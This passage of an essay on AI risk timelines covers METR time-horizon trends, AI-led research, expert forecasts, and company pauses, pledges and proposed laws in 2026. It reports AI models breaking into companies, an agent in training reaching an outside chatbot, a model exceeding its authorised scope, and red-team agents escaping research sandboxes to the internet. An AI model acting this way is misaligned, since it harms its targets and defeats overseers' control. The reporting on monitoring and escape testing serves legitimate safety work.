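METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, publishes the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has an even chance of completing.

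METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the January figures for 2024 onwards imply a doubling every 89 days. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project are all close to four months.

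As an example of what these rates mean, consider how long it would take to get from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours:

- 167 ÷ 16 ≈ 10.4, which is about 3.4 doublings
- at one doubling every 4 months: 3.4 × 4 ≈ 14 months
- at one doubling every 7 months: 3.4 × 7 ≈ 24 months

The calculation starts from an uncertain number. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in March it corrected an assumption in its method, which cut some recent results by up to 20 per cent. Most employers would also require an agent to succeed much more than half the time. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing each of ten tasks in a row would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, if the chances were independent.

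Even a perfect measurement of task length wouldn't let us predict when AI could kill everyone, because task length doesn't measure that ability. An agent that could do a month of programming would still not control factories or be able to run without people, two of the requirements that the RAND researchers identified. But a system can do serious harm well before it can manage month-long tasks, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The trend does suggest that sceptics who rely on what agents can't do today may have to revise their list of limitations within a year or two.

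### AI that does AI research

Progress could speed up further if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, as Good predicted. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised this work. The figure is Anthropic's estimate of its own product, and the company acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

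OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took between four and eight hours, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

These figures needn't mean an explosion yet, because the work left to people limits the pace of research until AI does nearly all the work. Suppose AI did its share instantly, while people took as long as before to do the rest. With a share of 26 per cent, research would take 74 per cent of the time it used to, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. With a share of 90 per cent it would go 10 times as fast, and with 99 per cent, 100 times. Experiments also need computing power, however well they are planned.

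Sceptics can fairly take the 1.35 as a sign that the feedback is still weak. But in the same calculation, most of the acceleration comes in the last few per cent of automation, so anyone waiting for a warning could see research speeding up manageably until shortly before it became unmanageable. In practice, slow experiments or a shortage of chips could keep the speed-up small even at 99 per cent automation. A paper by more than 20 researchers, reported on by the Brazilian magazine Exame in September 2026, includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

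### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of human-level AI vary by decades. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the early end, with medians from 2028 to 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median forecast in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, is 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

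In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. A similar survey the year before had put the first date at 2060. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

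Artificial general intelligence could arrive before the panel's median date of 2050. Combining the panel's two medians, which is only roughly legitimate, gives about a 40 per cent chance that it arrives by then (0.8 × 0.5). If preparation would take 15 years, starting in 2035 would mean accepting that 40 per cent chance of being late. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, human-level AI would not necessarily pose a danger of extinction, and nobody has shown how long after its arrival such a danger would follow, if it did.

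### Did companies stop in 2026?

The events of 2026 are a partial test of whether people stop at checkpoints. None of the models involved was a superintelligence, but the companies had reason to think something had gone wrong, and stopping would cost them money.

| When | What stopped | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's training of its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
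| August | Anthropic's outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | The break-ins by Claude models | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November |
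| 30 November | Anthropic's general release of new frontier models, and early training of its next one | A precaution, according to Anthropic | Training is due to start in January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff on call had let a run continue after an alert.

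The September pause also revealed problems that OpenAI would otherwise have missed. The company set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them get out and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that almost every service that still had an outside connection had such a flaw. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its most capable models without internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documentation before any such training run continues, though it describes the full version as a goal.

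Companies do sometimes pause, but most of these pauses followed an incident, and in every case the company itself decided when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. When it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, it tightened controls rather than halting, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers with its strongest hacking abilities restricted.

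The pauses were also short compared with the speed of progress. If METR's horizon doubles every four months, an 11-day pause covers about 9 per cent of a doubling and a six-week delay about a third. That may be enough time to repair a test environment, but it is unlikely to be enough to solve the problem Hubinger described, of aligning a superintelligence.

### Pledges and competition

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may give the lead to someone less careful. But if every company followed this rule, none would pause in a close race, when pausing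 would matter most.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the same pressure when he announced the August pause. He told reporters he felt an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). It has reason to wonder about their standards, because Google disclosed only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

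Investors may punish caution less than companies fear. Anthropic had been on the stock market for 11 days when it announced its delay on 30 November, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares jumped on the news. But one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would treat a year-long pause, or one that let a rival overtake.

The delay was modest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes an extra six weeks, during which the company is moving technical staff to safety work and improving protection against theft of its models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rules out anything like the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. He calls stopping AI development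 "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first and because he believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the company to judge the evidence against its own product.

### Agreements and proposed laws

Governments could remove some of the competitive pressure by making every company stop at the same point. So far the American government has mostly asked companies to check themselves. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

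On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system, and an auditor could help with that. But none of these milestones requires a company to stop training, whatever the auditor finds.

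Both leading companies proposed stronger checkpoints on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far a superintelligence may exceed people, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build a superintelligence than build one in a way that gave up human control. They suggest setting the limits with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among 10 possible fragments of text.

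Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki also admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without getting any closer to a limit based on perplexity alone, so the proposal would depend heavily on the other tests.

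Amodei wants a law instead. Under his proposal, as Diario TI describes it, public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Such a law would be closer to what the Checkpoints Argument requires, because someone outside the company could refuse permission.

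An American law would still not bind developers in other countries. Amodei wants coordination with China on safety and praises the White House for taking steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help each government learn of an accident after it has happened, but it doesn't let either government check that the other's laboratories have stopped.
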